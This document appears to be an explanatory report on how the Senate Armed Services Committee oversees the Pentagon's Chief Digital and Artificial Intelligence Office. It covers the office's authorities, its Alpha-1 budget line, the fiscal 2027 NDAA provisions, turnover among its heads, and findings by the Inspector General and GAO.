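# The Senate Armed Services Committee and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office: Authorities, Budget and Leadership

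## How the office was created and how the committee oversees it

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the adoption of data, analytics and artificial intelligence across the US Department of Defense. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, opened it in February 2022 by combining four separate teams. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change followed a September 2026 executive order in which President Donald Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Cameron Stanley heads the office. It supports two large programs: the War Data Platform and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for command and control and for combining intelligence. The older abbreviation,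 CDAO, refers to both the office and its head.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has a say over the office because it writes the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense funds but does not provide them. Several of the office's duties and reporting lines come from past NDAAs. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that only Congress can change the existing rules on AI, so the new name did not alter those duties or reporting lines. The rebrand did reduce the information available to outsiders. The office's new website names two officials, Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, and Pentagon spokespersons would not tell Vincent who was running Maven.

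### Four teams and three memos

The Defense Department created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to move AI from development into military use. It placed the center under the Chief Information Officer (CIO), who runs networks and computing, and told it to coordinate AI projects of more than $15 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The center's early work covered predictive maintenance, disaster relief and the health of troops. The Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, reported directly to the Secretary of Defense, and its leaders tended to credit this for its speed, Federal News Network reported. The Chief Data Officer, who by law reported to the CIO, had to make common, usable data sets available across the department. The fourth team ran Advana (from "advancing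 analytics"), a data platform under the Comptroller, the department's chief financial officer, who relied on it for the audit of the department's accounts.

A senior defense official who briefed reporters in December 2021 said that the JAIC, the digital service and the data office each worked "as if the others don't exist". The official said the teams did not combine their efforts, and nobody could set priorities where their work overlapped or left gaps. The House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a May 2022 hearing at which the office's deputy head, Margaret Palmieri, told members that her staff were combing through more than 40 founding documents. They had also found about 21 working groups with some oversight of the office's subjects, and had begun to cut them back.

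Hicks announced the merger in a memo of 8 December 2021, which she later attached to the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The new official would start on 1 February 2022 and report to her, and through her to the Secretary. The office absorbed the JAIC outright, and Hicks made it the JAIC's "successor organization", citing section 238 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, the JAIC's statutory basis. The Defense Digital Service continued, but with the CDAO as an "intervening supervisor" between it and the Secretary. The Chief Data Officer would only be "operationally aligned" with the new office.

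Operational alignment meant that the Chief Data Officer worked with the new office and the data staff moved into it, but the officer still reported through the CIO. Hicks could not change that reporting line because section 903(b)(3) of the fiscal 2020 NDAA required it. Both memos say that nothing in them should "be interpreted to supersede existing statutory requirements", and in February Hicks told the CDAO to draft a proposal asking Congress to let the data officer report to the new office instead. The department's 2024 charter for the office made the CDAO the Chief Data Officer as well, under a different statute. In March 2026 the Pentagon named Gavin Kliger Chief Data Officer, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's new chief data officer to push 'AI capabilities to warfighters'* (2026).

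The first of two memos dated 1 February 2022 added Advana to the office "to the extent permitted by current law". The Department of Defense Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of the effectiveness of the CDAO's work on AI governance credits the December memo with merging all four teams, but that memo names only three. The first February memo also made the CDAO a Principal Staff Assistant, a senior official who advises the Secretary directly, and gave it the older teams' powers: access to all the department's data, the JAIC's purchasing authority, special hiring rules, and the digital service's right to ask for waivers from internal regulations. John Sherman, the CIO, became acting head, to serve until, in Hicks's words, "the Secretary of Defense or I appoint someone".

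In the second memo, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks divided responsibilities between the CDAO and four other officials. The CIO kept cybersecurity, cloud computing and networks. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the department's chief technology officer, led AI policy from basic research through prototypes, and the CDAO took over from operational prototyping to use in the field. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment kept the lead in dealing with industry. The Comptroller kept the audit but now depended on the CDAO for the platform that supported it. The five officials were equals, all reporting to the top of the department. The division between the CDAO and Research and Engineering mattered much less after August 2025, when the Pentagon put the CDAO under that under secretary.

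By June 2022 the office had "fully merged and integrated" its component organizations, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office*. Hicks had wanted a permanent charter by 1 June 2022, but she did not approve one until November 2024. That charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), cancelled all three founding memos. Neither the memos nor the charter required a vote in Congress.

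### The committee's tools

The committee's most durable tool is statutory text, which binds every later secretary until Congress changes it. Examples include section 903 and section 913 of the fiscal 2024 NDAA. Section 913 requires the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, to report directly to the Secretary. The unit had previously reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, an arrangement that senior officials reportedly said had "impeded its influence".

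The NDAA also sets authorized funding levels. The committee's fiscal 2027 bill, for instance, would raise military aid to Ukraine under one program to $750 million, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's own summary. But authorization only permits a program and recommends an amount. The appropriations committees provide the money in separate bills and can choose a different figure. A funding limitation constrains the department more, because it stops the department from spending money it already has. Some limitations are outright bans, such as the 2027 bill's prohibition on using funds to remove the Army's prepositioned stocks from Europe. Others withhold part of a budget until the Pentagon does something, typically deliver a late report.

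The committee can also require reports and briefings. The 2027 bill calls for a briefing on the use of AI to detect biological threats. An entry in the House Armed Services Committee's list of amendments for the same year directs the CDAO to brief members on how the department buys commercial weather data, including who owns the data. Lawmakers can put such demands in the bill itself or in report language, which is the directions and explanations in the committee's report on the bill. The House list also includes a briefing request described as "direct report language." Report language is not law, but officials mostly follow it because they will need the same committee's goodwill a year later.

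Senators can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, for facts that the department may not volunteer. The committee's 2027 bill would have the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, examine the Pentagon's use of nondisclosure agreements. The Congressional Research Service has suggested a similar study of how different reporting structures affect the department's ability to field AI. The committee can also hold hearings, its only oversight tool that lets senators ask officials follow-up questions in person. In March 2025, for example, its cybersecurity subcommittee held one on the use of AI in cyber operations.

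### A post without Senate confirmation

The Senate can also reject candidates for many senior Pentagon jobs, but the head of the CDAO does not need its confirmation. For jobs that do, the president sends a nomination to the Senate, which refers it to the committee that handles the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Appointee Positions Requiring Senate Confirmation and Committees Handling Nominations* (2013). The Department of Defense's *DoD PAS Positions* lists its confirmed posts, which are those that a statute says the president fills "by and with the advice and consent of the Senate". Hicks created the CDAO by memo and reserved the appointment to the Secretary and herself. In December 2021 the Pentagon had not yet decided whether to pick a military officer, a political appointee or a career official. Stanley's arrival was consistent with this process,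 as Secretary Pete Hegseth announced him as the next CDAO in a speech at SpaceX's site in Starbase, Texas, AI Spectrum India reported.

The committee loses considerable leverage because the CDAO does not need Senate confirmation. Senators can ask a nominee for commitments before the job begins, and a single senator can slow a confirmation down. The CDAO, by contrast, can change leaders without the committee hearing from the new one. The committee's leverage over personnel therefore depends on the confirmed officials above the office, at first the deputy secretary and, since August 2025, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Congress could require confirmation for the CDAO by law, as it did for the Pentagon's chief information officer, whose post lost its confirmed status and then regained it during the 2010s.

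### Where the office testifies

Most of the office's public testimony has taken place in the House, where it has appeared once a year since 2022, under four different heads. Sherman and Palmieri went before the House Armed Services Committee's technology subcommittee on 18 May 2022, and the subcommittee's chairman, James Langevin, called the hearing the CDAO's "inaugural appearance" in front of Congress. Craig Martell, the first permanent head, followed on 9 March 2023, in what his *Statement for the Record* (2023) describes as his first appearance before Congress. He returned to the subcommittee a year later (Martell, *Statement for the Record*, 2024). Douglas Matty testified there on 8 May 2025 (DVIDS, *DOD Officials Discuss IT and AI Posture With House Committee*, 2025), and Stanley submitted his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) for a hearing on 14 May 2026.

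Public Senate testimony by a head of the office is hard to find. The committee has held hearings on relevant subjects, but with other witnesses. At one, not long after the office opened, executives from Microsoft and Google urged the Pentagon to enable the new CDAO, according to Inside Defense. Senator Mike Rounds opened the March 2025 hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), by saying that members had just heard from the office, Cyber Command and the research agency DARPA in a closed session. The three public witnesses came from RAND, Scale AI and Cohere. Jim Mitre of RAND had drawn up Hicks's plan for setting up the office, and Dan Tadross of Scale AI had helped start the JAIC as a Marine.

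The pattern continued in 2026. The witnesses at a March hearing on the Pentagon's networks were the CIO and the head of the Defense Information Systems Agency (Nimitz Tech, 2026). On 19 May, five days after Stanley's House hearing, another Senate subcommittee held a hearing on science and technology. The witness list included Stanley's superior, Under Secretary Emil Michael, and three officials from the military services, but not Stanley (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). These absences leave senators with less of a public record to which they can hold the office's leaders, but they don't prove that senators lack information. Closed sessions can be franker than open ones, and staff talk to the department all year, though the 2024 charter routes the CDAO's contacts with Congress through the Pentagon's legislative affairs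 office or, for the appropriators, the Comptroller's office.

### From a Senate provision to law

A provision about the office usually starts as a proposal from a senator. One of the early fiscal 2027 submissions that With Honor (2026) collected would add threats from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, to the CDAO's responsibilities. The committee decides which proposals go into its bill, then votes to send the bill to the full Senate. That vote tends to be lopsided; it was 26 to 1 in July 2025, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The House Armed Services Committee writes its own bill. Negotiators from the two chambers settle the differences, both chambers vote on the resulting text, and the president signs or vetoes it.

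A Senate provision that is not in the House bill is subject to negotiation between the chambers. Federal Budget IQ noted that the conference would decide the fate of one such item in the fiscal 2027 bill. The same Senate bill would place the office under a new under secretary, and that proposal must also get through conference. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees attempts in both chambers' bills to check the Pentagon's power over policy. This shared aim may help, but the chambers must still agree on the wording. Negotiators can also add provisions. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* identifies AI measures in the final law that had been in neither chamber's version.

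## What the law lets the office do and what money it controls

Congress has given the head of the office, the CDAO, a broad duty to coordinate AI work, a legal right to data held elsewhere in the department, and very little say over anyone else's budget. An official with only a duty to coordinate can call meetings and write plans, but others may ignore them unless the official also has the power to direct. Control of money can matter more than either, because a program without funds stops no matter who supports it.

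### Coordination and the Governing Council

Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, the legal basis of the JAIC and then of the office, is mostly about coordination. It requires the Secretary of Defense to set up activities to coordinate how the department develops AI and moves it into military use, and to give one senior official the main responsibility for them. That official must write a strategic plan, speed up the fielding of AI and oversee AI policy. The official can see information about the military services' programs only as far as the Secretary considers appropriate. Congress amended the section in the fiscal 2021 NDAA to name the JAIC, which probably explains why Hicks took care to call the new office the JAIC's successor. Later defense bills use the section's definition of artificial intelligence, so Congress could not simply repeal the section if the office disappeared.

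Senators Joe Manchin and Mike Rounds, who led the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, proposed a larger change in October 2023 in the U.S. Senate's *S. 3004* (2023). Two months later, Congress enacted the bill's two parts as section 1521 of the fiscal 2024 NDAA. One part concerns data, and the other replaced a paragraph of section 238 with one providing for a Governing Council headed by the CDAO.

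The bill's list of Council members includes four under secretaries (for acquisition, research, intelligence and policy), the Chief Information Officer, the director of cost analysis and the top acquisition official of each military department. It does not include the Comptroller, who assembles the department's budget. Several members outrank the CDAO, and one, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is now the CDAO's superior. It seems doubtful that the CDAO could overrule the other members.

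The Council has little power to overrule them anyway. It must meet at least twice each fiscal year, and its job is "policy oversight". It issues guidance on ethics and on who may have access to data and models, recommends operational uses of AI, and oversees an education program. It also keeps a "data decree scorecard", which tracks how well the services and agencies follow the data-sharing rules that Hicks issued in 2021. Nothing in its list of duties lets it cancel a program or order a service to do something. The committee does get regular reports from the Council, which must report to the congressional defense committees at least every 18 months, whether or not anyone holds a hearing.

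The fiscal 2025 NDAA also requires the Council to identify AI models that would endanger national security if an adversary obtained them, and to propose ways to prevent that. It gave the Council no new power over the services.

In the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Congress mostly added groups. The committee had proposed a cross-functional team, drawn from several parts of the department, to assess AI models and oversee their use. Congress kept the proposal in negotiations between the two chambers as section 1533, with the CDAO as the team's leader. The team could become influential if every service has to use its method of assessing models. Section 1535 created the AI Futures Steering Committee to consider more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence. Congress put the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge of the steering committee, so the CDAO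 is one participant among several on the longest-range questions about AI.

### What happens if a service refuses to share data

The data clause of section 1521 comes closest to a power to direct. In the words of the U.S. Senate bill, the CDAO has "the authority, but not the requirement, to access and control", on the Secretary's behalf, all the data that the department's components collect, acquire or use. Hicks had already granted this access by memo, but since December 2023 only Congress has been able to withdraw it. Because the CDAO isn't required to use the authority, it can let a service keep running its own databases, and the committee can't accuse it of breaking the law if it never uses the authority at all.

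If the Army refused to share a set of personnel records, the CDAO could cite section 1521, which covers all components and makes no exception for the services. The Army might answer that the Privacy Act restricts disclosing them. That act permits sharing within an agency with officials who need the records for their work, so the Army's argument would probably fail if the CDAO could show a need.

The CDAO has a legal right to the records, but the clause provides no deadline, penalty or appeal if the Army still refuses. The CDAO does not command the Army's staff and can't make them open the database. The Governing Council can discuss the dispute, but the Army's acquisition chief is a member and the Council can't issue orders. The CDAO would have to take the dispute to the deputy secretary or the Secretary, now through the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Either of them can order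 the Army to comply, because title 10 of the US Code puts the whole department under the Secretary's authority, direction and control, the formal term for full command. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2023 NDAA, which the data clause cites, also requires the deputy secretary to hold the heads of components accountable for making their data available.

Congress wrote a firmer rule for the Chief Information Officer (CIO) than for the CDAO. Under section 142 of title 10, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a military department or defense agency "may not develop or procure information technology" that does not meet the CIO's standards. This prohibition binds the Army directly, without an order from the Secretary. The CIO also has full command of the Defense Information Systems Agency and reports directly to the Secretary. Section 1521 contains no comparable ban, such as one on AI systems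 whose data the CDAO cannot access.

### Buying things and reviewing other people's budgets

The office inherited the JAIC's authority to make its own purchases. In section 808 of the fiscal 2021 NDAA, Congress told the Secretary to delegate acquisition authority to the JAIC's director, who had until then relied on other organizations' contracting staff. Congress capped new contracts under this authority at $75 million a year and set the authority to expire on 1 October 2025. The cap did not limit the office's total spending, since another organization could still sign a larger contract for it. The office needs either an extension from Congress or a new delegation from the Secretary to keep buying under its own authority after the expiry date.

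The CIO also has a way to influence other components' AI budgets that the CDAO lacks. Under section 142, the military departments and defense agencies must send the CIO their proposed budgets for networks, cybersecurity and related work before they send them to the Comptroller. By 31 January the CIO reports to the Secretary on whether each proposal is adequate. By 31 March the Secretary must tell Congress which proposals the CIO declined to certify, and what the Secretary intends to do about them.

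The CIO can't change any figures in this process. But if a service underfunds its network security, the armed services committees will hear about it in the spring, while they are preparing the NDAA, so the service has a reason to settle with the CIO beforehand.

The nearest equivalent for AI is one of the Governing Council's duties. When the CDAO considers it necessary, the Council may review AI program funding to check that investments follow the department's AI policies. The review doesn't assess whether funding is sufficient, so a service could pass while spending far too little on AI. Budgets also don't have to go to the Council before they go to the Comptroller, and Congress gets no list of those that failed. Some AI spending may fall under the CIO's review of information technology, which would give the CIO more formal say over it than the CDAO has.

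If the committee wanted the CDAO to have real influence over AI spending, it could use section 142 as a model. This would take the department some time each year and might annoy the services. It would also let senators regularly see AI budgets that they now have to ask for.

### Following one budget line

The office's own money is spread across several lines of the defense budget. Alpha-1 Development Activities is the most useful line to follow because the committee singled it out in its fiscal 2027 bill. It funds shared AI tools: labeled data, systems for building and testing models, simulation, and access to commercial generative AI.

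The line's recent history is in HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, a commercial copy of Pentagon budget data:

| Fiscal year | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $52.9 million | Actual |
| 2025 | $53.3 million | Enacted |
| 2026 | $582.6 million | Requested |

The 2026 request was almost eleven times the 2025 amount, but this overstates the growth. HigherGov describes a large part of the request, a project called AI & Autonomy Enterprise Enablers, as both a realignment and an expansion, so some of the money probably paid for work that had been elsewhere in the budget. The project includes rapid trials with generative AI companies and the AI Theater Cloud, whose shared computing environments support operations in Ukraine and cooperation with Australia and Britain. The 2025 figure was probably flat because the military spent that whole year under a continuing resolution,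 which generally holds programs near their previous level.

It is unclear how much of Alpha-1 the office itself controls. The budget data list the Office of the Secretary of Defense as the line's manager and name the CDAO's office as one of several partners in the new project, along with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Innovation Unit. But the committee evidently expects the CDAO to answer for Alpha-1. Section 1629 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, would stop the department from spending more than 85 percent of the year's Alpha-1 money until the CDAO briefs both armed services committees.

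The required briefing covers a different program, the War Data Platform, formerly called Advana. The committee wants to know how the office chooses applications for the platform, how it measures whether that process works, and how other components will pay their share. It also wants a plan for opening parts of the platform to competition. If components reimburse the office for hosting their applications, the office gains income that depends on keeping them as customers, which is quite different from having power over their budgets.

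The amount held depends on how much funding Alpha-1 receives. If it received the amount requested for 2026, the department could spend $495.2 million before the briefing and the other $87.4 million only after it. The held amount would be larger than the program's entire 2025 budget. At the 2025 funding level, the hold would affect only $8 million.

Withholding even the larger sum might not affect the CDAO for a while. A program that spends evenly over the year takes more than ten months to reach 85 percent, and the Pentagon normally has two years to commit research money, so the office could put off the briefing for most of a year without running short. The next section of the bill is stricter with the Comptroller, withholding 25 percent of a line for information systems until the Secretary explains how the department will modernize its pay systems. Two other sections would restrict travel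 funds for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees the CDAO. A hold on travel involves little money but can have an effect sooner.

The committee's funding table would authorize a sum for Alpha-1, but the appropriators must provide the money. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommends $1,072.703 billion for the programs in its bill, only about $25 million below the request. The appropriators can still move large sums between programs within that total, so the close match does not guarantee Alpha-1's funding. The total excludes military construction and nuclear weapons programs, which the NDAA authorizes but other spending bills fund. Alpha-1's 2026 request would be about 0.05 percent of the 2027 total.

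### The AI provisions in the 2027 bill

Fifteen sections of the U.S. Senate bill, 1641 to 1655, are devoted to AI. Their subjects include the large-scale use of AI agents, security standards for those agents, forecasts of demand for AI, biosecurity requirements for AI purchases, and human oversight of the use of force. Some sections overlap with the office's existing work. For example, one concerns adding alternative models to the department's generative AI platform, and Alpha-1 helps pay for such models.

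The CDAO is not automatically in charge of work that Congress requires on AI. Section 1636 requires the Secretary to develop a strategy for using AI to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The CIO and the assistant secretary for cyber policy must brief Congress on the strategy every year for three years, but the CDAO has no named role. When Congress gives a duty to the Secretary, the Secretary chooses who does the work and can later reassign it by memo.

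Section 1634 would require large AI contractors to notify the Secretary within 72 hours of learning of an acute national security risk, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The Secretary would pass the notice to the CDAO's office, the CIO, Cyber Command and several others. The section would not give the CDAO power to suspend the contractor or take the model out of use. The two armed services committees would get their own notice within seven days, so senators would not have to rely on the CDAO to hear about an incident.

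The office would also have to follow new department-wide rules when it buys AI. Section 1637 would require competition for purchases of AI applications, cloud computing and foundation models, which it defines as broadly applicable models with at least a billion parameters. The government would keep exclusive rights to the use of its data, and contracts would have to protect the government from being locked in to one vendor. These rules would matter particularly to the office because its two large programs depend on outside software. They also fit with the committee's request for a competition plan for the War Data Platform.

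None of this was law in early December 2026. The committee sent its bill to the full Senate on 15 June. A month later Senate Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

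On 3 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining the NDAA with a stopgap spending bill before government funding ran out on 11 December. Thune said the NDAA had come together well enough to pass if attached to another bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Negotiations continued on the wider package, including a Democratic proposal to block funds for offensive operations against Iran. Until a final NDAA containing section 1629 becomes law, the CDAO can spend Alpha-1's money without giving the briefing.

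## The office's leaders, its 2023 strategy and what auditors found

If section 1629 becomes law and Cameron Stanley still heads the office, he would give the Alpha-1 briefing. The office has had five heads since it opened in February 2022, not counting the deputies who ran it between appointments.

### Five heads in under five years

| Head | In post | Months |
|---|---|---|
| John Sherman (interim) | February to June 2022 | 4 |
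| Craig Martell | June 2022 to April 2024 | 22 |
| Radha Plumb | April 2024 to January 2025 | 9 |
| Douglas Matty | April to December 2025 | 8 |
| Cameron Stanley | Since January 2026 | 11 so far |

Sherman, a career intelligence official, stayed on as CIO while he ran the new office. He had largely merged its four teams by June 2022, when Martell took over.

Martell had led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft and had earlier taught computer science at the Naval Postgraduate School. His priority was improving the quality of the department's data. In February 2024 Hicks announced a first working version of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which connects sensors and commanders across the services. Martell's office had run the experiments that led to it. He left that April and later became chief technology officer of Cohesity, a data security company.

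Plumb, an economist who had worked at RAND, Facebook and Google, came from the Pentagon's acquisition office. She concentrated on moving AI tools from trials into wide use. Her main program, Open DAGIR, let competing companies build applications on data that the government continued to own. In December 2024 her office and the Defense Innovation Unit set up a cell with about $100 million to speed up generative AI projects. Plumb was a political appointee and left when the Biden administration ended a month later. Open DAGIR may continue without her, since section 1637 of the U.S. Senate bill would make contractors follow its principles when they store government data.

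Margaret Palmieri, the deputy, ran the office until Matty took over in April 2025. Matty, a retired Army officer, had helped found the Army's AI Integration Center. He wanted the military to adopt commercial AI quickly, and in mid-2025 his office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Pentagon later labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was still fighting the label in court in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Matty left in December 2025, reportedly to work on Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense system. Andy Mapes, now the principal deputy, appears to have filled in until January.

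Stanley had led Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI program, and returned to the department from Amazon Web Services. His stated priority is putting AI into everyday military use. Newsroom America reported that when he announced the office's new name in November 2026, he said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the Maven Smart System now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.

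Stanley's office has also reorganized the War Data Platform. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Mapes said that the platform's predecessor, Advana, had accumulated many tools that didn't serve the whole department. The department has since split it into three programs.

The clearest result under Stanley so far came in September 2026, when an auditor gave the platform a clean opinion on its financial controls, according to Newsroom America. This type of opinion means the controls worked over a period of time, not just on the day of the inspection. It covers only the platform. The Pentagon hopes to get a clean audit of the department's accounts as a whole by 2028.

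### What turnover does to promises

The three permanent heads who have left served an average of 13 months. Martell served more than half of their combined time, and the other two each stayed for less than a year. Including Sherman lowers the average to about 11 months. A change of administration explains Plumb's departure, but Matty left while the same president and secretary were still in office.

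This makes testimony a poor way to hold the office to its promises. A promise made at a hearing has no legal force, and a new head can drop it without explanation. Members can question the new head about it only if that person appears before them. Martell is the only head who has testified at two of the House subcommittee's annual hearings on the office, and he left about a month after the second. Plumb's nine months as head fell between two of those hearings. The Senate committee has even fewer promises on the record.

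Congress's formal reporting requirements don't fit these short tenures well either. The Governing Council only has to report every 18 months, and Martell is the only head who has lasted that long. The committee can partly protect itself by assigning a duty to the post, as section 1629 does, so that a successor inherits it, though the successor may still know little about why the office made its earlier decisions.

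Turnover also seems to have reached the level below Stanley. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury, named program director for Maven in August 2026, no longer held that job in November. The source also suggested that several other senior positions were empty. One unnamed source is thin evidence, but if the source is right, the committee can't count on the senior staff to remember what a departed head agreed to.

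### The 2023 strategy

Hicks published the Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy on 2 November 2023, during Martell's tenure. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, it replaced the department's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. It built on narrower documents about software, network security and trusted AI, which stayed in force. Demarest (2023) noted in *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden’s executive order* that the Pentagon had only recently set up the structures that govern its data and AI.

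GAO had found that the department's nine earlier AI strategies and plans did not fully describe resources, investments or risks, MeriTalk reported. After the 2023 strategy came out, GAO marked its recommendation for a more complete strategy as implemented and closed.

The new strategy had six goals. The department would improve its data, build infrastructure that organizations could share, and recruit and keep people with digital skills. It would work more closely with outside partners, strengthen governance while removing policy obstacles, and deliver tools for both business operations and combat. The strategy was meant to help commanders make faster and better decisions.

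The strategy arranged this work in an "AI hierarchy of needs", a pyramid with good data at the bottom, analytics and metrics in the middle, and responsible AI at the top. The upper layers depend on the lower ones. For example, a model that predicts when helicopter parts will fail isn't much use if mechanics have kept incomplete repair records. The office therefore had a reason to work on databases before models. In May 2026, after Martell had left, Mapes still described modernizing the "data layer" as essential to the office's work, Federal News Network reported.

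Hicks and Martell preferred fast, decentralized adoption to a single schedule for the whole department. Teams would release tools early and improve them using feedback from users. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, says the services and agencies would carry out the strategy based on their own assessments of their maturity. A service with good data could therefore move ahead without waiting for the others. But if each service assesses its own maturity, the committee has no common standard for telling which ones are behind.

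### A strategy without a plan

The 2023 strategy set six goals but attached no dates or budgets to them. It left the office to develop performance measures later with the CDAO Council, which oversees data governance across the department. The one clear task it gave the office was to write an implementation plan, a document that says who will do each task, by what date and with what money.

That plan was still a draft in June 2024. Officials told the Inspector General that it was late because the strategy had taken longer than expected. In March and May 2024, a working group with people from 44 organizations met to develop ways to measure progress. The office had only recently approved the plan when the Inspector General published the evaluation in November 2024, a year after the strategy was released. Plumb left two months later, and a new administration took over.

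In July 2025 the Trump White House published an AI Action Plan that called for the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. The August 2025 memo moving the office cited this goal, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hegseth replaced the 2023 strategy with a new AI strategy in January 2026. He called for an "AI first" military on a wartime footing, set new timelines for AI development, and told the department to measure how new tools affect its missions, according to GAO. He also wanted AI models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. The CDAO had to bring existing AI policy into line with the new strategy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

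Hegseth's strategy is closer to an implementation plan than the 2023 document was. It created a set of "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader, and told the CDAO to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. The committee could easily check whether the office meets that deadline, but would find it harder to check whether 30 days leaves enough time for testing.

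Section 1648 of the U.S. Senate bill for fiscal 2027 would require an update to the department's data strategy and its implementation plan. Updating the two together makes sense after the earlier delay, and data probably needs the attention, since Hegseth's strategy is mainly about AI.

Two nearby sections of the bill would require dates and resource estimates, both of which the 2023 strategy lacked. Under section 1641, the CDAO would build a shared system for using AI agents across the department, and the Secretary would have to send Congress a roadmap with timelines and resource needs by 15 January 2028. Under section 1644, the CDAO would forecast demand for AI, using data that include the services' AI budgets. The first briefing on the forecast would be due by 15 September 2027, with further briefings alongside each budget from fiscal 2028 to 2031.

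### The Inspector General's evaluation

The Department of Defense Inspector General originally planned to examine how the office made policy and how it bought AI. The evaluators found enough problems with strategy and policy that they focused on those and left purchasing for a possible later evaluation. They analyzed documents and interviewed officials from the CDAO's office, the CIO's office and the office that manages Pentagon directives.

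Auditors found that the office's basic documents were overdue. Besides the implementation plan, the charter and a companion instruction on AI policy were still drafts in June 2024, two years after the charter's deadline. Officials blamed the coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff to publish policies. Officials in both the CDAO's and CIO's offices said the lack of policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's responsibilities.

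The evidence of delay is strong because the deadlines can be checked against the drafts. The effect on the military is less certain, and the evaluators concluded only that the department "may not" be getting the full benefits of AI. They did not judge whether the office spent its money well, a question that would probably have interested the committee more.

The Inspector General recommended that the office finish the implementation plan, review which older guidance to cancel, and approve the charter and the instruction. The office's acting deputy chief for policy neither agreed nor disagreed but supplied the newly approved plan, and the Inspector General closed that recommendation. The other recommendation stayed open until the office could show it had published both the charter and the instruction. Hicks approved the charter that month.

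### Counting the AI workforce

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published that December, found that the Pentagon could not identify who worked on AI. The House Armed Services Committee had requested the review in its report on the fiscal 2022 NDAA. GAO examined strategies, workforce plans, laws and guidance, and interviewed officials. The department had defined AI work roles and identified some relevant occupations, such as computer scientists. But it had not decided who would record those roles in its personnel systems, or by when, so it could not tell which positions required AI skills or forecast how many people it would need.

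GAO recommended that the CDAO assign responsibility for defining and identifying the workforce and set a timeline for doing so, and that the under secretary for personnel align the department's workforce plan with its other plans. The Pentagon partially agreed with all three recommendations and proposed changes to the wording.

In August 2024, under Plumb, the department sent GAO a plan for staff to code the AI work roles by September 2026 and for the department to finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027. The department said it would need more money to carry out the timeline recommendation in full. By September 2025, GAO had received no further information. GAO listed the first two recommendations as open and the third as partially addressed, because the workforce plan had improved but still used inconsistent terms.

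Bot Mutiny reports that GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026. The September 2026 date for coding the roles has passed. GAO published the recommendations while Martell led the office, the department promised the dates under Plumb, and Stanley has inherited them. The committee can at least ask him about written recommendations, which it might not have been able to do with an oral promise from Martell.

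### Three of ten posts

GAO's October 2026 report began with a request in the committee's report on the fiscal 2025 NDAA. The committee asked GAO to review how the Pentagon carries out and oversees its guidance on "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The audit began in September 2024 and took about two years, according to Bot Mutiny. Plumb led the office when the audit started, Matty took the job and left it while the audit was under way, and Stanley was head when it ended.

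The finding that attracted the most attention was that an office set up in 2022 to oversee responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The figure covers only the Responsible AI Division, one unit within the CDAO, according to EconoTimes. A 2023 memo had authorized the ten positions, including one for an AI ethicist.

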